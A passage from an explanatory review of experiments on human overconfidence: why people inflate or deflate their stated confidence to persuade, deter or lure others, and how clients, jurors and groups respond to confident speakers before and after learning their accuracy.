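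Choosing flattering feedback may not involve self-deception. Someone about to write an essay praising her own performance has a practical reason to check answers she is sure of, because she can then mention them. Also, if biased searching were the main way people inflate their beliefs, the persuasion task should have inflated participants' beliefs more when they could choose their feedback. Soldà and colleagues predicted this but found no clear evidence of it.

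Soldà and colleagues also concluded that higher beliefs made people more persuasive. In the combined data from participants who chose their own feedback, each additional answer that persuaders believed they had gotten right raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.63 answers. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing the writer's beliefs, which they admit is restrictive. The persuaders also stated their beliefs after writing their essays, so writing the essay may have raised their beliefs, rather than their beliefs making the essay more persuasive. Because of these problems, the random ball in Munich is better evidence that higher beliefs make people more persuasive.

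### Scaring off a rival, or luring one in

People also express confidence to influence competitors. If a company sounds certain that it will dominate a market, others may decide not to enter. A pool hustler does the opposite, playing badly so that a stranger will bet against him. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, created both situations in a laboratory in Amsterdam.

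Their 464 participants solved similar puzzles and stated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, with pay under a proper scoring rule. The researchers also paired each of them with a rival for a contest that the higher test score would win. The main versions differed in what the rival could see and do:

- In the baseline, nobody saw anyone else's stated chance, and everyone had to compete for €10.
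- In the deterrence version, the rival saw the speaker's stated chance and could take a smaller sum instead of competing. The speaker then got €10 without a contest.
- In the hustling version, the speaker got €25 for winning and €15 even for losing, but only €10 if the rival stayed out.

Men stated an average chance of 65% in the baseline, 73% when they wanted to deter a rival and 53% when they wanted to lure one in. Women did not raise their stated chance to deter rivals, but they lowered it from about 61% to 51% to lure them in. This drop was not quite statistically significant on its own, but in an analysis that accounted for test scores, the drop was about 15 points for both sexes. In a further version, rivals saw the stated chance but had no decision to make, so speakers had nothing to gain by influencing them. Men then stated only three points more than in the baseline, a difference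 that could easily be random variation.

The speakers' claims probably had the intended effect on rivals. When rivals could take €5.50 to stay out of the deterrence contest, 23 of the 25 who felt at least as confident as the speaker claimed to be chose to compete, compared with 4 of the 23 who felt less confident. Rivals in the hustling version behaved similarly. They seem to have mostly believed the speaker's figure, even though they knew how the speaker would benefit.

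Speakers didn't take full advantage of this trust. Charness and colleagues calculated that someone who was 60% sure should have claimed 80% to deter a rival and 20% to lure one. On average, men exaggerated by less than half the optimal amount, and women didn't exaggerate at all. Both understated their chances by much less than the optimal amount.

### Wanting status

The prize in these experiments was money, but people may also exaggerate to win respect. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) tested this motive in the last two of its six studies. In Study 5, people who wanted status more were more likely to overplace themselves on a task. In Study 6, the researchers prompted some participants to want status, who then rated themselves higher on skills that would help them gain it in business. Participants in Study 6 were not about to meet anyone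 they had to impress, so the study tested the motive without a particular audience.

In *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, Mayiwar and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered replication of Study 5. They again found that people who wanted status more were more overconfident, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19, or 0.31 with a different measure of the desire for status. They then tried to produce overconfidence by randomly assigning people to a competitive or a cooperative setting. People in the competitive setting wanted status more, and those who wanted it more were more overconfident, but the setting had no direct effect on overconfidence. Because the researchers randomised the setting but not the desire for status, people who want status may differ from others in ways that also make them overconfident.

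The experimental evidence that wanting status causes overconfidence therefore comes mainly from Study 6. FORRT's catalogue entry, *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, lists the replication of Study 5 but none of Study 6.

### Debaters who can't choose their side

Students in a laboratory have little practice at persuading people and little to gain from it, whereas competitive debaters practise for years. Debate tournaments also assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. For each motion, the debaters learned their side and had 15 minutes to prepare. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after it.

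The surveys measured debaters' confidence in a position rather than in their own ability. Debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where the truth would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, the statement was about how many British people saw the EU's open-border area as a disadvantage for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely teams on a given side were to win most of the other debates on the same motion. The researchers left out each debater's own debate so that a high opinion of her speaking skills wouldn't affect her answer. Debaters could win money for accurate answers to both questions. They also divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

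After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already rated factual claims that favored their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and were about 6 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. The two sides' donations hardly differed. After debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points and the gap in confidence was about 8. Most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts, but just as biased about which side would win.

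Schwardmann and colleagues put the average effect across their three measures at 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the average in seven laboratory studies. That comparison understates the field results on overconfidence, because most of the laboratory studies did not deal with people's own ability. They had people negotiate wages, argue a fictional lawsuit or recommend investments for commission. The two that dealt with ability were the Munich experiments, with an effect of 0.31, and Soldà and colleagues' online study, with 0.11. The debaters' two belief measures, at 0.26 and 0.23, fall between them. The laboratory average may also be too high, since other researchers who repeated one of the lawsuit experiments found about half of the original effect.

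In the online tournaments, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs barely changed, at 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The gap in confidence about which side would win fell from 9 points to 5, but this estimate is so imprecise that the larger prize may have had no effect or may have removed the bias altogether. The results therefore provide no clear evidence that a prize ten times larger made debaters more accurate.

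Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) independently reanalysed the data in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* and confirmed the main results using several other statistical methods. They also found that women became about four points less biased than men about which side would win. Compared with their answers at the start of the tournament, debaters arguing for a motion moved towards their own side on the facts, while those arguing against it barely moved. Schwardmann and colleagues had instead compared debaters' beliefs with the judges' and concluded that both sides persuaded themselves equally. It is therefore uncertain which side moved more, but the gap between the two sides is not in doubt.

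### Sincere belief or deliberate lying

Deliberate lying, self-esteem and plain error don't explain why the contestants in Munich raised even their private answers, so at least some of the exaggeration seems to be sincere. Some doubt remains because they had very little to lose by answering wrongly.

In Amsterdam, speakers gave only one figure, and their rivals saw it, so the men trying to deter rivals may have been bluffing. But men who received a rival's figure still stated an average of 76% in the deterrence version, 11 points above the baseline, even though their rivals never saw their figures. They also seem to have believed what they stated. They were twice as likely as women to enter the contest rather than take €5.50, and their higher confidence accounted for most of the difference. If they had knowingly inflated their figures, they should have entered less often than women who stated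 the same confidence, and Charness and colleagues found no sign of this.

Charness and colleagues suggest that men exaggerate out of habit in competitive situations, because it so often works, without checking whether anyone is watching. Hustling is less familiar and takes more thought. Only the speakers who stood to gain from it lowered their figures, and the researchers suspect that these speakers didn't believe what they said. If so, the same people may exaggerate sincerely in one situation and lie in another.

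Speakers' sincere beliefs could be a by-product of preparing a case rather than a means of deceiving others. Someone preparing a case looks for points in its favour, and may then forget how one-sided the search was. The debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance explained 14% of the bias in factual beliefs and 44% of the bias about which side would win. This fits Mercier's view that biased beliefs are a by-product of the way people reason. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side got slightly better marks from the judges, as von Hippel and Trivers would predict. However, the evidence was weak (p < 0.10), and biased beliefs could help speakers persuade even if they arose as a by-product.

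In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) ask whether this kind of persuasion counts as self-deception. By Pinker's definition, it does only if the person also retains an accurate belief. A large enough reward for accuracy might bring that belief out, if the person has any access to it. The debaters' €50 prize tested this, but the results were unclear and concerned their side of a motion rather than their own ability. The Munich experiments always offered €3 for an accurate private answer, so they can't show whether contestants would have given a lower figure for a larger prize.

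## Experiments on clients and jurors who cannot check the speaker

Inflated confidence helps a speaker only if audiences respond to it. Experiments that measure this response usually use a fictional character or an actor as the advisor or witness. Some participants get a more confident version of the speaker than others do, but the advice or testimony is equally good.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that several earlier studies let advisors express whatever confidence they felt. The confident advisors were more persuasive, but they also tended to be more accurate, so people may have been right to follow them.

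### Choosing between forecasters

Students in Price and Stone's experiment chose between an overconfident stock forecaster and a reasonably calibrated one who was right just as often. They had some information about the advisors' accuracy, but it was hard to use. To judge calibration, a student would have had to pick out the forecasts an advisor made with, say, 90% confidence, count how many came true, and repeat this for every other level of confidence. Sah and colleagues suspect this effort is part of the reason the students relied on confidence instead.

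Another possible reason is that these forecasts had only two outcomes. If a share rises, an advisor who gave it a 90% chance of rising was closer to the truth than one who gave it 60%. Suppose two advisors make the same predictions about 20 shares and get 12 right, but one is always 90% confident and the other always 60%. The 90% advisor comes closer on the 12 correct predictions, and the 60% advisor comes closer on the other 8. A client who only counts how often each advisor came closer will prefer the overconfident one by 12 to 8.

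That tally doesn't measure the size of the misses. The average squared error, where lower is better, is 0.33 for the overconfident advisor and 0.24 for the calibrated one. Someone who said "50%" about every share would have scored 0.25, so by this measure the overconfident advisor's percentages were worse than no information.

Sah and colleagues also mention the argument of psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen that people may like extreme probabilities because they separate the options more clearly. An investor with twenty shares to choose from gets little help choosing among them from an advisor who says "60%" about each.

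This explanation doesn't work for numerical estimates, where a confident answer need not be an extreme one. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a study in which 187 undergraduates judged how confident people were from their answers to ten questions. They thought someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a second part, 163 people played a paid game guessing prices. They heard suggestions from an audience, such as $60 or $63, and picked audience members to advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had given more precise figures, which sound better informed but are no more extreme.

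Confidence impresses some people more than others, but it isn't clear which people. In Price and Stone's third experiment, the overconfident advisor seemed to appeal more to students who enjoy hard thinking, and also to those high in right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to established authority. In Palmeira and Heath's study, reflective people were more impressed by moderate confidence. Enjoying thought is not the same as being inclined to reflect before answering, so the two results may not conflict, but they make it hard to say that confidence misleads only people who don't think carefully.

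The effect that Palmeira and Heath found disappeared when there were signs that the outcome was fairly certain. That makes sense if reflective people compare an advisor's confidence with how predictable the subject is. Anyone who knows how share prices behave would think an advisor foolish for being 95% sure of next week's price, but not for being 95% sure that a new fridge will last a year.

Palmeira and Heath also found that people take variation in an advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise. An advisor who says "95%" about some shares and "55%" about others appears to know which are the better bets, so she might seem more expert than one who says "85%" about all of them, even though her average confidence is lower. An advisor can fake this variation too, because a client who never sees the results can't tell whether the "95%" shares did better than the "55%" ones.

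### Selling advice

Students who choose between fictional advisors lose nothing if they choose wrongly. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore instead set up markets in which real advisors tried to sell their advice. Advisors competed for customers in the first experiment, and each dealt with a single customer in the second. They were overconfident in both, but more so when they had rivals.

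Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* quotes a *New Scientist* article that describes one of Moore's markets. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on.

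This trend disappeared when the guessers could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser. Suppose four advisers are each 60% sure. If three of them say so and the fourth says "65%", the fourth gets all the guessers who go by confidence, and the others have to say "70%" to win them back. An adviser with no rivals only has to sound more reliable than the guesser's own guess, so if the guesser is 40% sure, saying "60%" is enough.

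The single-adviser version also helps rule out two other explanations. If advisers had become more precise only because they got better at guessing weights, they should have done so with or without rivals. And because the same advisers changed their answers from round to round, the trend can't have come only from buyers picking people who were overconfident all along.

In a third experiment, Radzevick and Moore found that competition drove advisers to overconfidence even when the advisers varied in quality. Those who were better had a real advantage to offer, but buyers couldn't easily tell a good adviser's honest confidence from a bad one's exaggeration, so good advisers were still under pressure to sound surer.

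### Looking competent in a group

People at work often have to decide whose judgement to follow even when nobody is selling anything. Anderson, Brion and colleagues first studied how groups treat their overconfident members, and later ran experiments on the desire for status.

In Study 1, 38 pairs did a geography task, first alone and then together, and then rated each other. People who had overrated their own performance got higher ratings from their partners. To separate overconfidence from ability, the researchers predicted each person's self-rating from their actual score and counted anything above the prediction as overconfidence. For example, if people with a certain score typically think they did better than 60% of others, someone with that score who claims to have beaten 80% counts as overconfident by 20 points, and someone who claims 50% counts as underconfident by 10.

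A weakness of this method is that one short test measures ability imperfectly. A woman who knows a lot of geography might happen to get several questions wrong. Her high opinion of herself would then count as overconfidence, even though her partner would be right to be impressed. Some of the link between overconfidence and status could therefore reflect real knowledge.

The next two studies partly address this. In Study 2, business students working in project teams read a list of names, events and books and marked the ones they recognised. Some items, such as "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo", didn't exist, so real knowledge couldn't explain why a student claimed to recognise them. The students who claimed to know more of the invented items had higher status in their teams at the end of the term. In Study 3, the researchers artificially raised some people's confidence, and these people also gained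 status. Study 3 is better evidence that overconfidence itself raises status, because the students who claimed to know invented items may have been unusual in other ways.

In Study 4, the researchers compared the behaviours that went with overconfidence with those that observers took as signs of ability, to find out what makes overconfident people seem competent. Overconfident people talked more, used a confident tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calm and relaxed. They did not have to boast to seem competent. These behaviours are hard to hold against someone later, because answering first and looking comfortable is not a claim to be right.

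FORRT's catalogue lists no replication of any of these four studies, so their results rest on the original samples.

### Eyewitnesses and expert witnesses

Jurors are in a worse position than most clients. They can't replace a witness or test her on an easier case, and it may never become clear whether she was right.

In 1988 the psychologists Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Thomas Stuve showed students a videotaped robbery trial that depended on an eyewitness. The students were more willing to convict when she said she was 100% sure that she had identified the right man than when she said she was 80% sure. They gave little weight to circumstances that affect how well people remember a face, such as whether the robber wore a disguise. Sah and colleagues note that confidence can be only weakly related to accuracy, and a witness's certainty may make jurors forget to ask how well she saw the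 robber.

An expert witness gives an opinion rather than a memory, and here the most confident witness did not do best. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster, in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (2009), filmed actors playing an expert at the sentencing stage of a murder trial. The expert testified for the prosecution that the murderer was likely to be violent again. The researchers filmed three versions of the testimony:

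- With low confidence, the expert had a quivering voice, corrected himself, sat awkwardly and asked the lawyer to repeat questions.
- With medium confidence, he spoke clearly at a moderate pace, sat up straight and said "I am reasonably certain".
- With high confidence, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward, said "I am certain" and made statements about "always" and "all".

The mock jurors were 299 psychology students, after the researchers had excluded those who would never impose a death sentence. Each watched one version and rated the expert on a 20-item credibility scale, which covered confidence, likability, trustworthiness and knowledge. They rated the low-confidence expert by far the least credible and the medium-confidence expert the most credible, with a small but statistically significant lead over the high-confidence expert (p = 0.013).

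A pilot group had thought that the high-confidence expert was more confident than the medium one, but jurors in the main experiment rated the two about equally confident and knowledgeable. The high-confidence expert's loud voice and absolute statements made him seem less likable and trustworthy, but no surer. The ratings therefore don't quite support the conclusion that jurors like confidence up to a point and then punish any more of it.

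Cramer and colleagues suggest that jurors may have thought the expert cocky, or marked him down to correct for confidence that he hadn't justified. Either could be true, but the experiment doesn't show which part of his performance lowered his ratings, because the versions differed in volume, speed, posture and wording. The high-confidence script also borrowed from a stiff, technical way of speaking that earlier mock jurors had found less convincing. An expert who said "I am certain" in the calm voice of the medium version might have done better or worse than the one who was "reasonably certain".

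The jurors also said how likely they were to recommend a death sentence. Their ratings of the expert accounted for about 47% of the variation in their answers, beyond the effects of their support for the death penalty, sex, ethnicity and jury experience. When all four parts of the credibility scale were analyzed together, trustworthiness and knowledge predicted the recommendation but confidence and likability did not. So confidence seems to affect the recommendation only if it makes the expert look knowledgeable or trustworthy. However, this analysis used the jurors' ratings rather than the version they had watched. A juror who had already decided on a death sentence might have rated the expert more highly for agreeing with her, so the analysis doesn't show how much an expert's manner can affect a sentence.

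Lawyers may not be choosing the experts whom jurors find most credible. Cramer and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges and lawyers preferred highly confident experts who drew definite conclusions.

### "I am not sure" and "57 percent"

An expert who says "I am reasonably certain" in a steady voice sounds confident while admitting some doubt about his conclusion. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons varied the confident manner and the admitted doubt separately. Participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with the help of advice based on betting markets, so the advice was good and only its presentation changed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes the wordings Gaertig and Simmons used.

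The researchers made an advisor sound less confident by adding "I am not sure, but I think" to the prediction that the Chicago Cubs would win. They made the advice less certain by changing the prediction itself, so that some advisors gave the Cubs a "57 percent chance" or said they were "more likely" to win. For total scores, some gave a range, such as 197 to 217 points. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

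Advisors who gave a percentage, a range or "more likely" did as well as those who gave a flat prediction, or better. Saying "not sure" counted against an advisor, and so did "probably" from an otherwise confident one. Since "probably" and "more likely" mean almost the same thing, people seem to have reacted to how the advisor sounded as well as to how much doubt he expressed.

Clients may have had good reason to treat "I am not sure" differently from "There is a 57 percent chance." The first describes the advisor's own knowledge and suggests that a better-informed person might be sure, while the second describes the game. If the betting market also gives the Cubs a 57 percent chance, hardly anyone could honestly be more certain, and an advisor who knows the figure has done his research.

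These participants couldn't check whether the Cubs would win, but they knew from general knowledge that no baseball team is certain to win. They could therefore tell that an advisor who said flatly "the Cubs will win" was either exaggerating or leaving something out. Clients who know less about the subject, such as a patient hearing that an operation will work, may not be able to tell. So the result probably applies best where everyone already knows that the outcome is unpredictable.

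Participants also had no money at stake in their ratings. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, therefore measured whether people followed uncertain advice when money depended on it. They ran twelve studies, mostly about sports, with 17,615 participants in total. In a typical study, football fans guessed the total points in each game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while the other half also saw that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. All the fans then chose whether to submit their own guess or the model's, and could win a bonus for accuracy.

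In eleven of the twelve studies, people chose the advice more often when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The pattern held for good and bad advice, for wide and narrow ranges, and whether or not people knew the advisor's track record. In two of the studies, the advice came from a person rather than a model.

A range could persuade people even if they don't like uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people use it to judge their own guesses. A fan who guessed 70 points might keep that guess after hearing that the model predicts 45. If she also hears that the total will probably be between 30 and 60, her guess starts to look unreasonable, and she may switch to the model's prediction. On this explanation, the range persuades her because it sets definite limits on which guesses are plausible.

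### Doubt about the facts and disagreement among experts

Scientists often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 publications on this question, which contained 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in total. The results had seemed contradictory, with some experiments finding that uncertainty damaged belief in a message or its credibility and others finding that it helped. Gustafson and Rice sorted them by the kind of uncertainty that people read about:

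| Kind of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Deficient | More research is needed on the question |
| Technical | The sea will rise by 7 to 15 cm |
| Consensus | Scientists disagree about the question |
| Scientific | Future discoveries could change the current view |

Most of the harmful effects came from experiments on disagreement, and disagreement never helped. People who read about contradictory findings in health news, for example, thought less of the research and were less inclined to follow its advice. Technical uncertainty, meaning ranges and probabilities, had either positive effects or none. This agrees with Gaertig and Simmons's results, in a setting where the audience knows much less about the subject than a baseball fan knows about baseball.

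The agreement is encouraging but not as strong as you might expect from the number of participants. Gustafson and Rice looked at whether effects were positive, negative or absent, and an experiment can fail to find an effect because it was too small. They also found that people's existing beliefs often changed how they reacted, so opposite reactions in different groups can cancel out in an average. They left out private conversations and experiments that spread uncertainty over several messages, so the review doesn't cover a client who talks to two advisors in turn.

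### A taste for confident people

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from differences in what they compared. The table lists some of the contrasts.

| Source | More certain version | Less certain version | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Stone | Extreme probabilities | Moderate probabilities | Extreme |
| InvestmentNews | A precise price, such as $63 | A round price, such as $60 | Precise |
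| Chicago Booth Review | "The Cubs will win" | "I am not sure, but I think" they will | "Will win" |
| Chicago Booth Review | "The Cubs will win" | A 57% chance that they will | 57%, or no difference |
| Gaertig and Simmons | A best guess alone | The same guess with a range | With a range, in most studies |

People reliably prefer an advisor who seems sure of herself, but they don't require her to be certain of the answer. An advisor who calmly says that a share has a 60% chance of rising won't necessarily lose clients to one who says it will certainly rise, but she may lose them to one who just as calmly puts the chance at 90%.

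An advisor can put numbers on her uncertainty and still mislead. The ranges in Gaertig and Simmons's sports studies came from past results or betting odds, so they were about as wide as they should have been. An overprecise advisor could claim a 75% chance that a game's total score will fall between 40 and 50 points, when a 75% range should be 30 to 60. She would seem both candid about uncertainty and more knowledgeable than her rivals. Radzevick and Moore's customers favored confident advisors in much this way. Only someone who kept track of many games could show that the advisor's ranges were too narrow.

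It is harder to say how strongly audiences prefer confidence outside the laboratory. Price and Stone's students did not actually hire anyone, and the bonus in the sports studies was at most a few dollars. A family investing its savings has more reason to check an advisor's record, although Sah and colleagues found that people made less effort to check more confident advisors. It also matters whether experimenters ask people's opinions of an advisor or observe their behavior because, as Sah and colleagues point out, people may say they dislike a very confident advisor and still move their estimates towards hers.

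The mock trials leave out more of what happens in a real trial. Cramer and colleagues' jurors were 19 years old on average, and only eight had ever served on a jury. They watched one expert and answered without discussing the case. In a real trial, a juror who found the expert cocky could tell the other eleven. The defence could also call its own expert to contradict him, and disagreement between experts is the kind of uncertainty that did the most harm in Gustafson and Rice's review. If both experts claimed to be certain, jurors might trust neither, or they might trust whichever had the better manner.

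## Experiments on audiences who learn that the speaker was wrong

An advisor who exaggerates her confidence takes a risk if her clients can find out how often she is right. The *calibration hypothesis* is that audiences penalise overconfidence once they learn how accurate the speaker was. Sah and colleagues describe a related *presumption of calibration*, in which people assume that a confident speaker is usually right until they see evidence that she isn't.

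When an audience has no evidence, this idea and the confidence heuristic both predict that people will favour the more confident speaker. Their predictions differ after a mistake. If people simply find confidence impressive, a confident speaker should keep her advantage over a hesitant one who made the same mistake. If they trusted her because they assumed she was calibrated, the mistake should hurt her more than it hurts the hesitant speaker.

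It would be reasonable for a juror to react in the second way. Suppose she thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful witnesses are right 95% of the time when they say they are certain, and careless ones 60% of the time. If the witness turns out to be wrong about something she was certain of, the chance that she is careful falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 11%

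The juror should then lower the estimated chance that the witness's next confident statement is true from 78% to about 64%. If the witness had said she was only 60% sure, the juror would learn little from the mistake, because even careful witnesses get 40% of such statements wrong.

### Witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie tested the hypothesis on mock jurors in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. A key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

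Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one, but the mistake reversed this. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who hadn't. But each version had only about a dozen students, too few to show that the two witnesses were equally persuasive.

In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they believed the uncertain witness more. The mistakes weren't about the accident, so participants must have treated them as evidence of how much to trust each witness's confidence.

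Audiences may forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had good reason to be confident. In *The benefits of knowing what you know* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident and concluded that credibility depends on whether a witness was justified in believing what she said. If a witness is sure that a crash happened at nine because she looked at a clock that turned out to be slow, her mistake gives the jury little reason to doubt the rest of her testimony. Sincerity may therefore protect a speaker less than von Hippel and Trivers expect, because an advisor can sincerely believe her 90% forecasts without having good grounds for them.

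Judging calibration takes mental effort. Tenney and four other researchers compared adults with children aged five and six in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011). *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes how participants heard about an accident from two witnesses, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One witness was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Both then gave further facts with full confidence. Most adults believed the witness who had earlier been unsure when she was wrong. The children believed the one who had always been confident, as did adults who had to keep something else in mind at the same time. A juror following several days of testimony may judge witnesses more like those distracted adults than like a student reading a short transcript.

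### Advisors with a visible record

The mock jurors had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong witness. Sah and colleagues instead offered a $100 prize when they asked 184 participants, nearly all students, to guess people's weights from photographs of their head and shoulders. More accurate guesses gave participants a better chance of winning.

Participants guessed the weight of the person in each photograph by dividing 100% among ten-pound ranges, for example 80% on 160 to 169 pounds and 20% on 170 to 179. They then saw advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident" that the weight was in a certain range, and could revise their guess. They knew the advisor had seen a full-body picture. After each of the first five photographs, they learned the person's true weight.

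The researchers invented four advisors and assigned one to each participant at random. Two were about 95% confident on average and two about 30%. At each level of confidence, one advisor was right all five times, and the other was wrong every time, by 20 to 40 pounds. At the end, participants rated their advisor on competence, trustworthiness, reliability and three similar qualities. The table gives the average ratings, along with those from a second study that also provided free feedback.

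| Advisor | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, 95% confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Always right, 30% confident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Always wrong, 30% confident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Always wrong, 95% confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In both studies, the confident advisor who was always wrong got the lowest rating, about 0.6 points below the cautious advisor who was always wrong. This supports the calibration hypothesis, although being right mattered much more, raising ratings by 1.3 points in the first study and 1.65 in the second.

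Participants were more lenient towards underconfidence. An advisor who is right every time but says she is 30% sure is very badly calibrated, yet she lost only a third of a point in the first study and no statistically significant amount in the second. People seem to object to confident mistakes more than to poor calibration in general.

Participants rated an advisor who had been confidently wrong lower than one who had been hesitantly wrong, but there was no sign that they used her advice less. To measure influence, Sah and colleagues divided the change in each participant's guess by the distance between the original guess and the advice, so that 0 means the participant ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. In the first study they measured this on five further photographs, where the advice came without any stated confidence or feedback. Advisors who had been right scored 0.84 and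 those who had been wrong scored 0.54, and their earlier confidence made no clear difference. The measure is imperfect because it also counts a change away from the advice as influence.

The mistakes in these studies were extreme. If an advisor's 95% claims were calibrated and independent, the chance of her being wrong five times in a row would be about three in ten million. Exaggeration is usually harder to spot. An advisor who says "80%" about 24 shares but is right only 65% of the time would get about 16 right instead of 19. A calibrated 80% advisor would get 16 or fewer right about 9% of the time by chance.

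Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident forecaster after seeing how the shares had done. Sah and colleagues suggest that she may not have been overconfident enough for the students to notice. Her stated probabilities were only 15 percentage points more extreme than her rival's, while the gap between the advisors in Sah and colleagues' study was 65 points. If they are right, the calibration hypothesis holds for gross exaggeration, but audiences may not punish modest exaggeration even when the results are public.

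### When feedback is missing or costs money

In the second study, Sah and colleagues divided 377 participants into three groups. One group got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy after each of five photographs, one got none, and one could buy it for one lottery ticket each time. A perfect guess earned two tickets. The table shows how much influence the advisors had.

| Feedback | Confident advisor | Cautious advisor |
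|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Confidence made a statistically significant difference only when feedback was missing or cost something. Without feedback, participants also rated the confident advisor as more credible (3.54 against 3.20) and couldn't tell which advisors were accurate.

People who had no feedback seem to have had some reservations about the confident, accurate advisor. They rated her 3.54, while people who knew she was right rated her 4.41. But they followed her advice just as closely as people who knew her record.

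When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once. Those who never did followed the confident advisor about twice as closely as the cautious one (0.83 against 0.42), while buyers followed both equally. Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

The researchers had assigned the advisors at random, though, and participants checked the cautious advisor more often. They bought feedback on her for an average of 1.58 photographs out of five, compared with 0.63 for the confident advisor. If people assume that an advisor's confidence matches her accuracy, they would probably see little point in paying to check one who says she is 95% sure. An advisor can therefore avoid scrutiny by claiming to be surer than she is.

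In the penalty model, the advisor faced a fixed chance *q* that somebody would check her forecast. In this study, the chance was about 32% for an advisor who sounded unsure and 13% for one who sounded sure. The confident advisor's expected penalty for the same error would therefore be about 60% lower. Whether this outweighs the extra checks that come with winning more clients probably depends on whether clients see the results automatically, as someone who bought the shares would, or have to look for them.

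Declining to buy feedback may have been reasonable, because it arrived after the participant's final guess about a photograph and could only help with later ones, of which there were at most four. A patient choosing a surgeon would have much better reason to pay for a check.

### Groups that did not punish overconfidence

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no such penalty in three studies of status. According to Tenney and colleagues, these studies either measured overconfidence as it arose naturally in groups or manipulated it. Confident people began with higher status. The overconfident people did not end up with lower status than those who had judged themselves accurately, even after the others got clear, objective information about how everyone had done on the task.

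This seems to conflict with the low ratings that confidently wrong advisors received in Sah and colleagues' study. One difference is what people were judging, since someone might lose faith in a colleague's guesses about weight but still respect her in general. A difference in feedback is unlikely to explain the conflict, because the feedback was clear in both cases.

Tenney and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how the speakers expressed their confidence. Sah and colleagues' advisors gave a percentage for a particular ten-pound range, whereas people in groups rarely state how sure they are and mostly convey it by their manner. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore manipulated confidence through tone of voice and posture. Tenney and colleagues' idea of plausible deniability suggests that manner is easier to disown than a percentage. If so, a group may have no definite claim to hold against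 an overconfident member.

### Words and manner after the truth comes out

Tenney and colleagues had people choose a partner for a task of recognising emotions in photographs of faces. The participants' scores and their partner's together determined their chances of winning $50. In the first experiment, 444 people recruited online chose between two men, one confident and one cautious, who had supposedly done a practice round.

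Half of the participants read a statement from each of two men. The confident one said he had done better than "the vast majority of people", and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which the men talked about things like where they were from and did not mention the task. The confident man stretched his arms over the chairs on either side of him and spoke firmly, while the cautious man hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants made a first choice, learned that both men had scored below average, and then chose again.

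The researchers repeated the experiment with an age-guessing task, with female candidates, and with students who met the candidates in person. In the last version, both candidates turned out to be average rather than below average. The table shows the share of participants who chose the confident candidate.

| Experiment | Statement, before scores | Statement, after scores | Manner, before scores | Manner, after scores |
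|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, recognising emotions | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Men, guessing ages | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
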